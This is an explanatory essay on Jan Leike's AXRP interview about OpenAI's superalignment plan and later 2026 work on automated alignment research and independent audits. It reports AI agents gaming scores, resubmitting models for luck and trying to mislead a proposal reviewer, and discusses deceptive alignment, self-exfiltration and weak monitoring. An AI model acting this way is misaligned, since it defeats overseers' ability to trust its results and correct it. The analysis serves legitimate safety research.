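# Daniel Filan's AXRP interviews on AI laboratories' safety plans, including Jan Leike on superalignment

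## The podcast, and what OpenAI promised in 2023

AXRP (pronounced axe-urp, short for the AI X-risk Research Podcast) is a series of long technical interviews with AI researchers. Daniel Filan, a computer scientist, launched it in December 2020 and publishes full transcripts. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, which Filan defines as the risk of a catastrophe that would drastically and permanently reduce humanity's potential. He asks each guest the reasons for their work and how it might make such a catastrophe less likely.

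Filan was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley when he started the podcast, and his first three guests were colleagues there, according to CHAI's *Daniel Filan Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2021). He finished his PhD in 2024. METR's *Daniel Filan* page also lists his work as a senior research manager at MATS, which trains people for alignment research, and on risk assessment at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

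Most AXRP episodes deal with a single paper or line of research, but two examine a laboratory's whole plan for keeping very capable AI safe. Episode 24, from July 2023, is an interview with Jan Leike, then of OpenAI, and episode 45, from July 2025, is an interview with Samuel Albanie of Google DeepMind. Leike appeared in the same month that OpenAI announced a plan with a deadline and a budget. Those specifics make his answers easier to check afterwards than most claims about the future of AI.

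### Alignment, and why OpenAI wanted a new method

A language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. This training alone does not make it a good assistant. It might respond to a question with five more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. OpenAI aligned ChatGPT largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

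In RLHF, a language model writes several answers to the same request and people rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns from those rankings to predict how highly a person would rate any answer. The developers then adjust the language model, over many rounds, so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. People judge only a sample of the answers, and the reward model scores the rest.

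Leike had worked on the method since its early days, and he told Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that he had not been sure it would work. It worked well enough that, on the tasks OpenAI's customers were paying for, people preferred the first versions of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to a model 100 times larger without this training.

The weakness of RLHF is that the reward model learns what people approve of, and people approve of things that sound right. This is mostly tolerable for a chatbot answering everyday questions, but a much bigger problem for superintelligence, an AI vastly smarter than humans that could also think faster and run in many copies at once. Nobody could confidently rank the outputs of such a system. Leike shared the common view that RLHF will not scale that far, because it assumes people understand in detail what the system is doing.

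### The announcement of July 2023

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 5, 2023), OpenAI admitted that it had no way to steer or control a potentially superintelligent AI, and said that one could arrive within the decade. It was therefore setting up a team called Superalignment, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" in four years. The team planned to build a roughly human-level AI that does alignment research, make sure it was trustworthy, and have it work on aligning superintelligence. OpenAI dedicated 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to this effort.

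Leike told Filan that the team wanted to work out how to align one AI system to one set of human values. He thought it was essential to decide whose values those should be, how to govern such systems and how to prevent their misuse, but he left those questions to other people. In a footnote, OpenAI said it would count the problem as solved only if the evidence convinced the machine learning and safety communities as well.

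Leike told Filan that the superalignment team had about 20 people, might have 30 by the end of the year, and would probably not pass 100 within the four years. (The work of making ChatGPT behave well had moved to other groups at OpenAI, with probably more than a hundred people.) He expected the growth to come from AI, as millions of "virtual" employees. If that is the plan, computing power is a much better measure than headcount of how serious the company is.

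Filan asked why the figure was 20% and not 5% or 80%. Leike said it had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, and he thought it plausible that the pledge exceeded all other investments in alignment combined. If the figure were much larger, people could reasonably doubt that OpenAI would follow through, since it also wanted to keep training state-of-the-art models.

The 20% applied to the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date", meaning what it already had in July 2023 plus whatever it had on order. Filan asked whether the proportion would stay the same as new hardware came in. Leike answered that it depended on how things went, but he was optimistic that the team could get more computing power if it found a good use for it. The pledge was therefore for a fixed quantity, not a lasting share. If OpenAI's total computing power grew tenfold, the same quantity would be 2% of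 it.

### What would count as on track

Filan asked where the team would have to be in two years. Leike worked backwards from the mid-2027 deadline. He wanted the automated alignment researcher to be mostly done by mid-2026. For that, the team would need to know by mid-2025 which techniques could align such a system, and to have broken the problem down until nearly all the remaining work was engineering.

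This gave the team about two years for the open research questions, though Leike himself said that experts disagree about the most promising directions. He wanted a goal that was ambitious but felt achievable, and that would still be useful if AI progressed very fast.

A lot also depended on how quickly the models improved, which the team could not control. The team had already tried using GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for alignment research, but it was not smart enough to help much. Leike said that if models stayed that weak, the project would overrun, but the problem would also be less urgent. If superintelligence looked likely to arrive in under four years, the plan would have to change.

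Filan then turned to the worrying case. He asked what would happen if, after four years, the models were capable enough to do alignment research, but overseeing them and understanding their internals had turned out harder than the team hoped. Leike replied that OpenAI would have to tell the public that it had missed its goal. What happened next would depend on the state of the world. He said there might be some way to get more time, or the whole approach might be misguided and the team should try another. When Filan summarized this as letting people know and then figuring out the next good thing to do, Leike conceded that it was "a pretty high-level answer".

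The answer is also thin, because it does not commit OpenAI to holding back a capable model while the methods catch up, and that is when OpenAI would have the most to lose by holding back.

### "Probably fine"

Leike was clearly aware of the expense, because he soon turned to a system that is "probably fine", which worried him more than one that everyone agrees is misaligned and nobody would deploy. Suppose a few experts still have doubts about the system, and deploying it would earn a billion dollars a week. The company decides to wait a week. The experts investigate, find nothing conclusive and ask for more time. Each week of delay costs the company another billion dollars in earnings, and the evidence may not get any better.

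Filan replied that the situation is almost worse than that, because under OpenAI's plan the system the company is holding back is also the one that should be doing the alignment research. Not using it could therefore reduce safety as well as lose the company money. Leike agreed.

This concession gives anyone who wants to go ahead a safety argument as well as the usual commercial one, and the worried experts have to answer both. Using the system only for research inside the laboratory, without selling access to it, would remove some of the commercial pressure. But it would not settle whether the system is safe to use for research, and Leike had said earlier in the interview that the real question was whether an AI doing almost all of the alignment work would lie about the results or use the opportunity to take over.

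His own solution was to get very good at measuring how aligned a system is, so that fewer cases are ambiguous. Leike hoped that auditors would be able to use some of his team's techniques, but he did not think the team should be the auditor, because it was not independent of OpenAI. He said people easily convince themselves of whatever they have an incentive to believe. OpenAI needed to convince people outside the company, which would require evidence it could show them and an independent assessment of that evidence.

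### The end of the team

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team before it reached its first checkpoint. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an investigation for Fortune, described how this happened. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Sutskever, who sat on the board, voted for the firing. Altman came back after the staff rebelled, while Sutskever lost his board seat and never returned to work. In mid-May 2024, ten months into the four-year project, Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other. OpenAI told the rest of the team, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company.

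Leike gave his reasons in posts on X. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that for months his team had been "sailing against the wind", sometimes struggling to get computing power. Later that month he announced that he was joining Anthropic, a rival laboratory, to continue the same work.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. They then set out an approach that Kahn read as putting much more weight on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on making future, more powerful ones safe. Leike's team had existed to work on the safety of those future models. He had told Filan that the name "superalignment" was meant to emphasize research on a problem nobody had yet.

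Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never gave the team anything close to the 20% of computing power it had promised. The team got a far smaller amount through the ordinary quarterly budget, and the leadership routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budget rounds. The sources also said that after Sutskever's departure nobody on the team had enough standing in the company to argue for more.

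These sources were all anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, so their accounts call for a bit of caution. They had a good reason to hide their names, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed the company to take back the equity of former employees who criticized it. Five of them said the shortage got worse after the November crisis, while one said it had been there from the beginning. But they agreed that the shortage was large, and Leike's posts under his own name also suggest that it was.

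OpenAI can be defended, but not very convincingly. The pledge covered four years, and according to one of the sources, nobody ever told the team how to calculate it. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or a percent or two at first and the bulk in the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI had not broken any promise by May 2024. It had also pledged the computing power to the problem and not strictly to one team, so other groups could have used it, and Kahn's sources could only speak to what this team received. But a company that plans to hand over most of the resources later has little reason to keep refusing small requests now, and even less reason to disband the group at the center of the effort. The more charitable conclusion, though still a criticism, is that the promise was too vague for anyone to hold OpenAI to it.

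Leike also talked to Filan about being accountable to the public. In the event, the public learned from Leike, after he had resigned, and from a journalist that the project was in trouble.

### Independent audits in 2026

The other safeguard Leike wanted, independent assessment, did come about to some extent, and Anthropic, the company he moved to, provides a good test of it. In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report*, a long assessment of the dangers from its own models. On misalignment, the company argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low". In February the rating had been "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters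 off*.

METR published its assessment of this argument in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Filan was not an author, but Beth Barnes had been his guest twice. The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models were limited in what they could do, and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. From examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also concluded that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

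This looks a lot like Leike's "probably fine". The risk is low for now, but the experts are not satisfied with the evidence, and the main source of comfort goes away as the models get better.

As an audit, the review only partly meets Leike's standard. The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, were outsiders willing to be harsh. But they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning better than its facts. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but as long as the company has a veto, readers cannot know whether a harsher review would have been published.

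Access improved soon afterwards. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. It also wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Earlier that year, OpenAI had also given evaluators access to its most capable internal models, along with Anthropic, Google and Meta, for a pilot exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

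More access created a new problem, because METR saw evidence it could not publish. Its team at Anthropic studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and published the results on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other AI developers. That may well be a good reason, and METR was free to give its overall conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

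But the November assessment's conclusion is worth less without the evidence, because the wider field has to take much of METR's judgment on trust. In September, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to "verify", and that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. In Cotra's view, readers may have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, but they should not have to trust its judgment on difficult scientific questions. Cotra works at METR, so this was partly a standard for METR itself. It is also close to the standard OpenAI set in its 2023 footnote, where success meant convincing the wider field.

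## Handing alignment research to an AI

Leike's plan depended on a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, which did not exist in 2023, so outside auditors could not yet judge it. Filan spent much of the interview asking what this system would do and whether anyone could trust it to do that work.

Leike expected to hand over one type of task across OpenAI's whole team, then another, while people concentrated on whatever was left, rather than replace researchers one by one. "Human-level" is therefore a loose description. GPT-4 already knew more facts than any person but was worse at arithmetic than a person with pen and paper.

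Leike divided alignment research tasks into two groups. The first is ordinary machine-learning work, such as coding an experiment, running it and looking at the results. The second is deciding which research to do, from very broad questions, such as how to make progress on interpretability (the study of a model's internal computations), to what to try next after finishing a paper. He expected the AI industry to automate the experiments anyway, because the same skills are used to make models more capable. His team would concentrate on automating the decisions, where he saw a lot to gain because the field was still so confused about what to do.

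### Why 99.9%

Leike wanted AI to take over 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research. A share this high matters because the work left to people limits total output. Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours of human work and AI takes over 900 of them. People still have to do 100 hours, so they can finish ten projects in the time one used to take. In general, if AI takes over a share f of the work, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − f). That factor is 10 at 90%, 100 at 99% and 1,000 at 99.9%.

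The formula gives a rather loose upper bound because it counts the AI's work as taking no time, even though a week-long experiment still takes a week. The share also has to be measured in working hours, not number of tasks, and the tasks people keep are likely to be the slow ones.

Checking the AI's work counts as human work too. If a person spends one hour checking every 20 hours' worth of work the AI does, the most research can speed up is just under 20 times, even if AI does 99.9% of the research. A thousandfold speed-up is possible only if people look at very little of what the AI produces. Leike accepted that nobody could look at all of it.

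### One generation at a time

Leike expected the first automated researcher to work out how to align the next, somewhat more capable version of itself, which would do the same for its own successor, and so on up to superintelligence. He told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast the same summer that the goal was to align a system about as smart as the smartest people doing alignment research. OpenAI could then run it with an enormous amount of computing power.

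The approach is attractive because each system only has to align a successor slightly smarter than itself, so nobody has to solve the hardest problem directly. But every step has to work. If each hand-over independently had a 95% chance of success, ten in a row would have about a 60% chance. The real steps would not be independent. A well-aligned AI researcher might repair its predecessor's mistakes, while one with a hidden flaw could pass it on to every later system.

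### What is left for it to solve?

Filan put a common criticism to Leike. An AI that can do alignment research has to be smart and creative, plan towards a goal, and think very well about misalignment, and that combination sounds dangerous in itself. OpenAI would have to align such a system before using it, and Filan asked what problems would be left if it managed that.

Leike replied that which skills models gain first is an empirical question, then talked about whether the system might improve its own capabilities. Filan tried again, asking what the system would need to solve that people would not already have solved in order to build it. Leike said he was not sure he understood the question and returned to the point about creativity. He gave a direct answer only when Filan asked more simply which problems he wanted the system to work on. Leike said he wanted it to work on how to align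 superintelligence. People would align a system roughly as smart as themselves, and that system would take on the extra problems that come up as its successors get smarter.

This answers the objection that nothing would be left. An automated researcher does a fairly narrow range of tasks, while a superintelligence could do almost anything, so people would want much stronger assurance than good test results. Leike hoped for some kind of formal verification, meaning a mathematical proof about how the system behaves, but he said that no one, including him, knew what the eventual solution would look like.

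Leike's answer on the danger was weaker. He proposed measuring dangerous skills separately from useful ones. OpenAI could test how coherently a model lies, or how well it can self-exfiltrate, which means copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) out of the company's control. OpenAI could then check whether the model becomes useful for research before it becomes good at these things.

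That might work for self-exfiltration, which depends mostly on hacking and persuasion. But a good alignment researcher has to work out how a model could fool its overseers. A model that can do this already has most of what it needs to fool them, so there is unlikely to be much of a gap between the two abilities to measure.

### Small tasks and the whole picture

Leike thought the system could do this work without long-run goals. A researcher might give it a finished paper and ask it to suggest follow-up experiments. It would only have to do well over the next few thousand tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes). A general recipe would then string many such tasks together, as people were already doing in 2023 with programs like Auto-GPT.

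Filan thought this was in tension with automating 99.9% of the research. He reasoned that working out what is needed for an aligned AI is a large part of the difficulty. Even a small task, like deciding what to do after an experiment, requires some idea of which project would most help solve superalignment in four years.

Leike agreed that the system needs the context, but said it could get it from the prompt. The training method is what matters. OpenAI could use process-based feedback, rewarding the system when a person thinks a proposed step looks good, without waiting years to see how the project turns out. OpenAI had recently tried this on mathematics, where people judged every step of a solution and a reward model learned from their judgements. It worked much better than rewarding correct final answers, although Leike thought it very unclear which approach would work better in the long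 run.

Leike also admitted that a system trained on small pieces of projects might be less capable than one trained on whole projects. This loss is an alignment tax, the capability or money a developer gives up to make a system aligned. A chatbot with a high alignment tax loses customers, but Leike argued that an automated alignment researcher does not have to compete in a market. He said the only real alternative is to hire more people, which is slow.

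Knowing about a distant goal is different from being trained to achieve it, and this distinction answers much of the objection. The argument about the tax is weaker, because the system does compete with the agents that the same laboratory uses to make its models more capable. If those agents have no such handicap, alignment research falls behind.

Leike's later work also suggests that the tax is hard to accept in practice. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 paper he co-wrote at Anthropic with Wen, Qiu and others, describes an experiment in which AI agents did alignment research. In development runs, the agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, so the researchers let them work freely for days to raise a single score. This gives up much of the safety Leike had hoped to get from small, self-contained tasks.

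### Speeding up everything else

Leike himself raised the problem that a model that can do alignment research can also do research on making AI more capable, and OpenAI could use the results to train a much stronger model soon afterwards. He answered that large training runs take months, during which the system is available for alignment work, and that nobody knew how many easy gains in efficiency were left. His main argument was that far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, so if both fields get the same amount of help, alignment gains more.

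This depends on what "the same amount" means. If 1,000 people work on capabilities and 100 on alignment, giving each field 10,000 virtual researchers reduces the ratio from 10 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1. But if AI makes everyone ten times as productive, the ratio stays at 10 to 1. The outcome depends largely on who gets the computing power, so the argument relied on Leike's team getting the 20% share that it reportedly never received.

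Filan asked whether the plan would contribute to a loop in which AI keeps improving AI. Leike thought a very fast jump in capabilities was "reasonably likely" with or without the plan, and that automated researchers doing thousands of years of work every week would be a very good way to try to keep up. That is a reason to have them ready, but they might still fall behind, because alignment research may be slower than capabilities research. Harmful behavior may appear only when an agent works for days, so each alignment experiment can take a long time, while feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

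In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that faster progress was creating new dangers and called for a voluntary industry slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

### Goals learned from text

Leike believed that language models are less goal-directed than other kinds of AI, at least to begin with, because they learn to predict the next piece of text, which doesn't force them to plan ahead. Filan pointed out that the people who wrote the text had long-term goals. Someone who writes a scientific paper, for example, wants to advance a research project and perhaps a career. A model that gets very good at imitating such people might pick up long-term goals as well.

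Leike answered that training finds simple patterns first. Even small models learn early to look for the last time a word appeared and predict whatever followed it. Modelling a person who has a long-term goal, acts on it and responds to events is far more complicated, so he expected it to be one of the last things a model learns. He added that people should test for it.

This is a reasonable argument about timing, and Leike claimed little more than that. But the automated researcher would be a late and very capable model, which is the kind his argument covers least. His argument also applies only to learning from text, and developers now train models to carry out long tasks as well. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of task the best models complete half the time rose from about one hour in March 2025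 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. Working towards an assigned goal for that long is not the same as having a secret one, but developers cannot count on their models being short-sighted.

### Leike's odds

Leike gave Filan five reasons for optimism:

- The evidence of recent years was encouraging. Language models arrive knowing a great deal about what people value, and RLHF had worked better than he expected.
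- Researchers can measure progress on alignment, so they can try things and improve them.
- Aligning a roughly human-level researcher is a much more modest goal than aligning superintelligence.
- He thought it was easier to evaluate alignment research than to do it, a claim that much of the training plan depends on.
- Language models suit the job, because most research tasks consist of reading and writing text.

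Filan questioned how useful the models' knowledge of human values was. He had no compact description in his head of how a superintelligence should behave, so a model could hardly find one in his writing. Leike replied that a smart enough model could still predict what Filan would think of a situation. He said the hard part would be getting the model to act on that knowledge, since a very competent sociopath also knows what other people want.

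Leike put the chance that some version of the plan would align superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% a year before. Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that put the plan's chance at 15%, but that was for success within four years, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Someone could believe both and conclude that the plan will probably work but miss its deadline, which would be fine if superintelligence also arrived later than expected.

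Leike's reasons support success at the first hand-over much better than they support an 85% chance of success for the whole chain. He said the progress researchers could measure had a good chance of getting them to the automated researcher, but would not get them all the way to superintelligence.

### Honest mistakes

Much of the worry about the plan is that the AI might sabotage the research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, argue that the plan could fail catastrophically even if the AI is not secretly working against anyone.

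One argument about handing alignment research to an AI starts from Leike's distinction between crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, and fuzzy tasks, where they often cannot. Alignment research has a lot of fuzzy tasks, since nobody can safely release a dangerous model to see whether it misbehaves. Researchers have to test something else, such as honesty in an artificial setting, and judge how much they can infer from the result. If people judge badly, an AI trained on their judgements will learn to produce research that looks right to them, and the remaining errors will be the ones they are least likely to catch.

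Some of those errors may also be ones that a human researcher would be unlikely to make and that a reviewer might not think to check for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Papers that are each correct can still add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a new model is as likely as not to be scheming, and each of ten papers halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. If they all rest on the same assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would leave the probability at 33%. AI researchers with the same weights and training are especially likely to share assumptions. In most sciences, later work would eventually expose the mistake, but here the laboratory may already have deployed the model by then.

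Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, offer a partial reply, based on an experiment at Anthropic. They argue that researchers can automate work with measurable results, where a benchmark (a standard test) replaces a fallible person in deciding whether a fix works. This is sensible and covers a useful part of the field. But someone still has to choose the benchmarks and decide what a good score implies about a model in the real world, which is the kind of judgement that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Chen and colleagues concede that their results may not extend to it.

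### What AI could do by late 2026

The best models are no longer too weak to help, as Leike said GPT-4 was. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimated how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

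These numbers are far below 99.9%. If AI had taken over 46% of all research work, the formula would allow a speed-up of at most 1.85 times, and the real share could be lower, since researchers choose which tasks to give to agents. The extra work agents do also may not produce as much extra research. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* noted that experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but that the company's computing power had also grown substantially, so it was hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development.

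The tasks in these figures are also mostly ordinary machine-learning work. The two Anthropic experiments are a better test of Leike's plan because the agents in them chose what to try.

Wen and colleagues gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 an open alignment problem: how to train a strong model using only the unreliable labels of a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Anthropic put the cost at about $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked.

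This is an impressive result, though the score somewhat overstates how well the agents did. They could submit answers as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on a production-scale Claude model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspected that they had implemented it badly, which may be right, but the discovery's practical value is still unproven.

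The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to find the correct label. On the coding problems, they ran the programs to see which worked, so they didn't need the weak teacher.

In the later experiment, Chen and colleagues assigned Claude Opus 4.8 agents to fix ten kinds of bad behavior in small models, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score and also helped on a test the agents had not seen.

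For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research proposed ideas for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours for each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison somewhat favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

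The comparison is more telling for Leike's second group of tasks, deciding what research to do. The researchers ran the agents 30 times with a human idea as a starting point and 30 times without one, with about the same results. In the earlier experiment, agents did better when people gave each of them a different broad direction, because otherwise they all converged on a few approaches. These results suggest that agents can already choose well among methods once someone has defined the problem and the score. But the agents didn't have to decide which problem was worth solving in either experiment, and Filan's point was that this decision requires the whole picture.

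Chen and colleagues also tried a small version of one generation aligning the next. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts, made over about 60 hours, used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

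This is the closest thing yet to a demonstration of Leike's central idea, and the result was better than a skeptic would have expected. But it was a single step between two models of nearly equal ability. Sonnet 5 was also trying to raise its score on the same automated audit that produced the final result, and that audit covered only ten known problems. Nobody has shown that the method would find problems people did not already know to look for.

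None of this shows whether the agents are trustworthy, because a skilled researcher can still misreport results. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. Most of these agents just resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Eight tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their proposals, and one of them reasoned about a forbidden plan, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of the cheating produced a winning method.

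That is a low rate, but it only includes the cheating that the monitoring caught. The researchers acknowledge that the agents were not trying very hard to hide it. Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed each case of cheating.

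## Training the automated researcher and checking whether to trust it

The agents in Anthropic's experiments mostly cheated to raise a score. Leike had a bigger worry about an automated alignment researcher. He told Filan that it could present results and techniques that would give more power to itself or a related system once people used them. OpenAI therefore needed training methods that would get the model to do alignment research well and honestly. It also needed validation methods to check whether the training had worked, and it would not train the model to pass those checks.

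Training alone is not enough, because a model may know what people want and still not do it. A deceptively aligned model, one that acts as its overseers wish while pursuing another aim, can earn the same rewards in training as an honest one. If OpenAI also trained on the validation tests, both kinds of model would learn to pass them, so the results would no longer help distinguish the two.

This separation is easy to lose. A laboratory whose model fails a test will probably change the training and try again. After enough attempts it will have a model that passes, but that model may still have the problem in a form the test does not detect.

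### From human feedback to critics

The training method Leike described in most detail was scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone. It builds on RLHF, where people judge outputs without help.

The next step is to add a critique model, a second language model that reads the output and points out flaws. People are bad at finding bugs in programs, but they can usually tell whether a reported bug is real. The developers then train the first model on the judgements people make with the help of these critiques.

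The process then repeats. A person and a critic supervise a new model on a harder task, and the new model can become the assistant for an even harder one. Leike and others call this recursive reward modeling. At each stage the assistant's job should be easier than the job it helps to judge, so people have a better chance of aligning the assistant first.

All of this depends on evaluation being easier than generation. Leike said that choosing a good smartphone is much easier than making one, and that peer review takes far less effort than research. Computer science has many problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. He believed the same was true of alignment research, since a reader can recognize a good paper without being able to write it.

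These examples support the claim to very different degrees. A computer can check a proposed solution to a logic puzzle completely, while a peer reviewer can miss a fatal mistake. Alignment research is much more like peer review. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022), which Leike co-wrote at OpenAI, acknowledges that evaluation is not always easier. Judging a plan to solve climate change may require answers to complex economic questions, and those answers may depend on predictions about the climate. Breaking the evaluation into smaller parts can therefore lead back to the original question.

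### Planted flaws

Leike wanted to measure whether critics help even on tasks where nobody knows the right answer. In his method, researchers take an answer and make a second version with a subtle flaw. They know where the flaw is because they added it. They then pick one of the two versions at random, show it to people with or without an AI assistant, and count how often those people find the flaw.

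Saunders and colleagues had already tried this with summaries of short texts. Some people wrote subtly misleading summaries, and others looked for the flaw. They found it 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with eight critiques written by a model. The help did not make them much more likely to accept invalid criticisms. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unassisted criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted ones. But summarizing a short text isn't very hard for people, so the experiment provides little evidence about work that is beyond them.

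Researchers can also use the same pairs of answers to measure the discriminator-critique gap. They train a copy of the model as a discriminator, trained only to distinguish the good version from the flawed one. They also ask the model to write critiques and measure how often it names the flaw. The gap is the difference between the two scores.

In an invented example, a model sees 100 pairs of programs, and one program in each pair has a planted bug. When the researchers ask for critiques, the model names the bug in 60 pairs. If it guesses on the other 40, it will pick the right program in about 20 of them, for a total score of 80%. After training as a discriminator, it picks the right program in 95 pairs, so the gap is 15 points.

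Leike would find a large gap very worrying because it would mean that the model can detect many problems it does not report. He called a small gap "somewhat reassuring". If a model generally reports the flaws it can detect, and one copy hides a Trojan (malicious code that waits for a trigger) in a program it writes, another copy should report it.

This assumes that training a discriminator brings out whatever the model knows. Leike thought it should, because training can adjust every weight in the network and so reach knowledge stored anywhere in it. He gave a rough calculation for the simplest case, where a single neuron (one of the network's small computing units) responds to bad code. Each labelled example would rule out about half the remaining candidates, so finding that neuron among a billion would take about 30 examples, since 2³⁰ is roughly a billion. He added that real networks do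 not work this way, so the calculation is a reason for hope and not an estimate.

Saunders and colleagues measured the gap slightly differently. They had a model write two answers, used either the discriminator or the critiques to choose the better one, and compared the quality of the choices. The discriminator led to better choices on summaries, and its advantage did not clearly shrink in larger models. The critiques led to better choices on addition and reading comprehension.

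A gap also does not prove that a model is withholding something. The researchers noted that a discriminator might recognize a careless author's writing style and mark the summary down without identifying any particular flaw, in which case the model would have no specific flaw to report in a critique.

### Critiques that sound right

Filan thought the whole scheme might have the same weakness as RLHF, which rewards answers for sounding right. With scalable oversight, people also judge the critiques. Ideally, they train a model to write accurate critiques and use it to train an even better critic. But they might accidentally train a model to write critiques that merely sound good, then use it to get even better at looking for critiques that sound good. The discriminator would then learn to detect things that seem like problems to people, whether or not they are.

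The discriminator-critique gap can fail to reveal this. Suppose, in another invented example, that people would recognize 70 of 100 planted flaws, and that both models have learned to look only for flaws of that kind. The discriminator detects all 70 and guesses right on half of the other 30, so it scores 85%. The critic names 68 and guesses right on half of the other 32, so it scores 84%. The gap is only one point, even though neither model can detect the 30 flaws that people would miss. The researchers could at least tell from the discriminator's 85% that it was missing some flaws, because they know how many they planted. They could not use this score to tell whether the models also miss kinds of flaw that nobody thought to plant.

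Leike agreed the concern was valid and called it one of the key things to figure out about scalable oversight. He proposed measuring how large the effect is in practice. OpenAI could deliberately train a deceptively aligned model and see whether scalable oversight catches it, or how much work it takes to produce one that evades it.

Filan suggested another kind of test, known as sandwiching. For example, people who know little law use an AI to answer legal questions, and lawyers then check whether the AI has fooled them. Leike found this interesting but limited, because experts are sometimes wrong and the people using the AI need to know something about the subject. In OpenAI's early trials, people who couldn't program did not know what to ask the assistant about code. Alignment research experts are also few and expensive, and they disagree about a lot.

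Leike preferred planted flaws because they do not require ground truth, meaning answers known to be correct. Filan replied that someone still has to know that the discriminator is detecting real problems and not apparent ones. Leike suggested having an AI plant the flaws. People would then have ground truth as long as they could trust that the altered version was worse, which they could check by looking at why it was worse. When Filan asked whether an AI could mislead people about this too, Leike said he probably should not call it ground truth, but that there were still ways to become very confident.

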